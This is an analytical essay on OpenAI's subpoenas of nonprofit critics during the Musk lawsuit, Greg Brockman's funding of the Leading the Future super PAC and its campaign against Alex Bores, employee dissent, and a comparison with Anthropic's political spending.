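### Kwon's defence and the critics' replies

Kwon argued that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode, whose funding "has not been fully disclosed", had been one of the first outsiders to file in Musk's support, and Kwon found it strange for a safety group to take Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon wrote that outsiders who enter active litigation should expect subpoenas, which are a routine way to gather facts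 and don't accuse the recipient of anything, and that an organization without relevant information could say so.

He also explained the visit to Calvin's home, saying that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often serve legal papers as a part-time job, and that the server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. This explanation makes the visit look much less sinister, but it doesn't account for the requests.

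OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was funding its critics, since he owned a competitor and had just organized a takeover bid. But a group's opposition to the restructuring was poor evidence of a link to him. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, wrote that most of the AI safety community was skeptical of OpenAI's move towards for-profit status.

Page, who had worked with several of the recipients on a campaign against the restructuring, gave the most detailed reply. He wrote that Encode was not a party to the case and that nonprofits often file amicus briefs without receiving subpoenas. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief. LASST, Eko and the Midas Project had not filed briefs, so Kwon's argument about joining the litigation could not apply to them. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring, and all of them had also publicly criticized Musk.

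Page's claim that Encode's brief had already answered OpenAI's question is less convincing. Encode said that nobody except itself and its lawyers had paid for the brief, but did not say who its own funders were.

Kwon said that the Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring and was one of several groups that had appeared "suddenly" after Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. That puts its founding around March 2024, just after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But public concern about AI was also growing then, and the timing is weak grounds for demanding a group's correspondence.

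Kwon defended the request about SB 53 by saying that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents first and then negotiate narrower requests. He thought critics were fixating on one word and ignoring hundreds of others that showed the focus was Musk. Lawyers do often ask for more than they expect to get, but OpenAI's lawyers limited other requests on the same list to Musk and could have done the same with this one. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, wrote that he had never heard of a company behaving like this.

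Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so possibly risked his whole career. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" and took no position on SB 53. He worried that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy", and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the episode with OpenAI's earlier non-disparagement agreements for departing staff, which the company had admitted were a mistake and corrected. Kwon, by contrast, defended the subpoenas.

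Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's work but criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

### How it ended

Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI never responded to Encode's objection. Kwon similarly said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that discovery had since closed. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for.

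Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. The judge had earlier allowed OpenAI to seek documents about Musk's attempts to buy it, but reconsidered in August 2025 after seeing how much the company was trying to "drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge then blocked further discovery on the bid and on any role Meta played, ruling that it had to wait. The decision supports the view that OpenAI was asking for too much, but it was not a ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas. Because OpenAI did not pursue Encode's refusal, no court had to decide whether the SB 53 request was proper.

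The subpoenas did not stop the bill or prevent scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston had complained that his subpoena arrived in the critical weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to allow the restructuring. They approved it that October with oversight conditions, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

Musk lost his case on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The verdict is also not evidence about who funded Encode.

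OpenAI has continued to accuse Musk of working against it through others. In April 2026 Kwon asked the two attorneys general to investigate Musk's efforts to block the restructuring (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). After the trial, OpenAI published a statement alleging that Musk had used intermediaries in a smear campaign and coordinated with Zuckerberg. OpenAI did not claim that he had funded Encode or the Midas Project, and it has not publicly produced evidence that he did.

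### Intimidation

OpenAI asked for far more than it needed to investigate Musk, and Kwon never gave a good reason for it. It is reasonable to suspect intimidation, but there are other possible explanations. Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he was not sure this was any better. The litigation schedule may also explain why Encode's subpoena came while SB 53 was pending, since OpenAI was pursuing Meta's documents in the same month. Internal messages about why the lawyers asked about the bill would settle whether OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics, but none are public.

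The subpoenas did harm whatever OpenAI's motive was. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life, and the Midas Project could not get insurance. Both groups kept criticizing the company, but others may have decided that was too risky. People who had confided in Encode also had reason to worry, because OpenAI had asked for messages that could have identified former employees who discussed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

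### Hypocrisy over regulation

The subpoenas are weaker evidence of hypocrisy, because a company can treat its critics badly and still sincerely want regulation. Most of the recipients Page listed had drawn OpenAI's attention by opposing its restructuring, a dispute about who controls the company and its profits. Only the requests about legislation bear directly on the charge. They show that OpenAI wanted to know what supporters of these bills were saying, but not that it wanted to defeat the bills.

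Kwon's defence is more damaging on this point than the subpoenas. He wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments on making it consistent with other standards. But Lehane had proposed to Newsom a route to compliance that would have let OpenAI avoid much of the law. Kwon could say this was not formal opposition, but his description left out how much OpenAI had asked California to give up.

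## The super PAC backed by OpenAI's president

In 2025 OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. By June 2026 OpenAI was presenting New York's RAISE Act as a model for federal law. That month Leading the Future finished spending about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, who wrote the act, out of Congress.

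A donation like Brockman's can undercut a company's endorsement. OpenAI's support for a safety bill gives legislators one more reason to vote for it, but anyone thinking of sponsoring the next bill also has to wonder whether the super PAC will spend millions against them, as it did against Bores. The donation can have that effect even if Brockman never speaks to a legislator. Charlie Blaettler, who works for the rival super PAC Guardrails Alliance, said some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because the public wants it, after setting up a super PAC to oppose candidates who support it (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*).

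### Leading the Future and its money

Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched in August 2025 with $100 million and planned to support AI-friendly Democrats and Republicans through donations and digital advertising. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor regulation the industry dislikes, and rewarding allies in both parties.

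Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, and it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It denies opposing all regulation. Its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, runs policy ads and does not have to disclose its donors. In 2025 the two ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

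The $100 million included pledges as well as money already paid. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports, based on federal filings, that the main super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. About $50 million of that came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, who are also investors in OpenAI. The Brockmans had paid $25 million of the $50 million they pledged, about a third of the total received.

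The group spent more on opposing Bores than on any other race. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district and finished second to Micah Lasher. The group gained little from his defeat, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. By mid-October, Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Bores, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and a spokesman for another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted contributing.

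By 21 October the group was trying to influence at least 48 House and Senate races. Many of the candidates it backed shared its aims. Rozen reported that Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, supported a federal law to block state AI rules. But the group also spent $200,000 backing Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that its largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a declared winner, and the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost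 nine of them. Most of the two industries' combined money came from crypto groups, however. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

### How closely OpenAI is tied to the group

OpenAI says it has no ties to Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity" and that OpenAI did not direct the group and could not see into its operations. It also said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

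The statement does not mention Lehane, who helped advise on creating Leading the Future and its affiliates. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane was consulted when the group was being set up but is not currently involved. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

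Lehane's advice to OpenAI's president about Leading the Future is the best evidence of a link between the company and the group, because Lehane's job as OpenAI's head of global affairs is to influence AI policy. It is much harder to say that he was acting as a private citizen than it would be for a researcher who advised a campaign at the weekend. People in AI policy circles also believe that Lehane chose Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, who had been Fairshake's main spokesman. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, but it remains unconfirmed.

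Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, told Transformer in text messages on 3 May that four entities funded the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal directly with Vlasto and the other leader, Zac Moffat. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI added that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either.

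Leamer and the two organizations may be describing the same money. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so the Brockmans' donation could have reached the nonprofit indirectly, and Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. If so, OpenAI's denials would be true, but Leamer, who heads the nonprofit, would have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, which is the confusion that the company says is unfair. Outsiders cannot check, because Build American AI keeps its donors secret.

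Build American AI's methods also embarrassed OpenAI. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies working for the group were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project then connected the group to two anonymous X accounts that posed as opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people worried about AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them and posted violent imagery. OpenAI had said in its 1 June statement that groups should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning fake grassroots campaigns. Days later Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind the accounts.

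These accounts are poor evidence that OpenAI controlled the group, since some of John Doomer's posts attacked Altman and the company is unlikely to have ordered those. The accounts do show what the donors' money can pay for when donors don't supervise it. Lehane told reporters that he disliked some of the group's tactics, but neither he nor Brockman is known to have asked the group to stop.

### Dissent inside OpenAI

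At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI staff asked Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, an employee told Transformer. They were also unhappy about some of OpenAI's policy work. Several employees welcomed the June statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, who said "I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said OpenAI could now show the statement to congressional staff.

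*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published by Semafor on 2 October, draws on internal Slack messages to recount these weeks. It begins with Kwon previewing the June statement for employees. About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times first made this public on 30 September, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

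Lovely's headline credits employees, and Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. But Brockman may have had doubts of his own, which complaints from staff then reinforced. Leading the Future had told the Times that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, so the payment was already late before the May meeting. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

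Other employees responded with donations. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) described the June launch of Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers, unions and parents fund to support AI regulation. By mid-July seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, Fearn reported. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and he put the same amount into another super PAC supporting Bores. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many OpenAI employees objected. Better evidence is that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates, including Bores, although Cerón Uribe gave $28,000 of that too.

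Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Fearn approvingly that the gifts suggested employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

Lovely himself argued in September, in a newsletter also called Obsolete, that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation by any means available. In Lovely's account, they use outside groups because many employees would object if the company did such things itself, and AI researchers are scarce enough that OpenAI has to listen to them. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, disagreed, writing that the super PAC and OpenAI's global affairs team have "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

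Lovely's explanation of why OpenAI cares what its staff think is persuasive, and the omission of Lehane from the June statement fits it. But the claim about motives goes too far. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 before the House voted, which they would not have done if they were determined to kill regulation by any means. Brockman also withheld $25 million from the super PAC, which he had little reason to do if its purpose was to fight regulation at a safe distance from OpenAI.

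### Whether the donation counts as OpenAI's act

The law attributes a personal donation to the person who makes it. OpenAI did not pay for Leading the Future, and nobody has produced evidence that it directs the group. Most employees' donations are not evidence of their company's policy, and the researchers who gave to Guardrails Alliance were not speaking for OpenAI.

A president's donation is different because a president helps decide what the company does. Brockman himself told Wired that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. The New York Times reporter Theodore Schleifer pointed out that with a personal donation "you can have it both ways," because a company can disown it when it causes trouble and claim it when it is useful. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future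 wants. If Kasten is right, OpenAI gains influence from the super PAC whether or not it asked for it.

The donation is best read as evidence of what one of OpenAI's most senior leaders wanted in 2025. It did not conflict with the company's lobbying at the time. OpenAI was asking the White House to preempt state laws and asking California for an easier way to comply with SB 53, and Leading the Future was campaigning for much the same thing. The donation therefore supports the critics' account of 2025, when OpenAI's leaders praised regulation but opposed most of what legislators proposed. In June 2026, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called the company and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin". This was less accurate by then because OpenAI had changed its position on state laws, though the money was already spent or in the group's account.

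Brockman could not take the money back, but he could have said publicly that the group should not use it against the author of a law his company supported. Instead he told only employees that he would not give more, and the public believed for months that another $25 million was coming. In October Brockman was one of six executives who, according to Rozen, had signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement, which includes work with independent auditors. His spokesperson declined to comment on his donations.

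Leading the Future has since moved closer to OpenAI's position. It endorsed the RAISE Act after it had become law, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed the legislature. These endorsements do little to remove the contradiction, because the network gave up nothing by making them so late and kept spending in support of candidates who opposed strict regulation. Other legislators had also already seen from the spending against Bores that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored such a law.

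The group changed its message shortly after OpenAI did, so OpenAI may have more influence over it than the company admits. But public opinion was moving towards regulation, and the group could have responded to that on its own. Andreessen Horowitz, the larger source of the group's money, had not changed its position in the same way. The firm also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315.

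### Anthropic's money

Anthropic has put far more of its own money into politics than OpenAI. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Axios (2026) reported that the nonprofit is tied to three super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee for employees' donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). OpenAI has no such committee.

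| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the AI company | None, according to OpenAI | At least $40 million from Anthropic, for policy work only |
| Money from its leaders | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Position on state AI laws | Wants a national rulebook to override them | Opposes preemption |
| Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

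Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. Critics should be as suspicious of that assurance as of OpenAI's phrase "personal capacity". Money for public education frees an organization to spend more of its other donations on elections. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million.

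Judged by corporate influence over elections, Anthropic deserves at least as much criticism as OpenAI. Sledge judges both companies this way, treating the two networks as rival parts of one industry trying to choose its own regulators. A safety advocate who condemns Leading the Future for letting AI money into politics should condemn Public First for the same reason.

The two companies' records differ on the separate charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic says it wants binding safety rules and opposes preemption, and it donates to a group that campaigns for both positions. Those donations may still be self-interested, but they match its public position. Brockman's donations, by contrast, paid for attacks on the author of a law that OpenAI says it supports.
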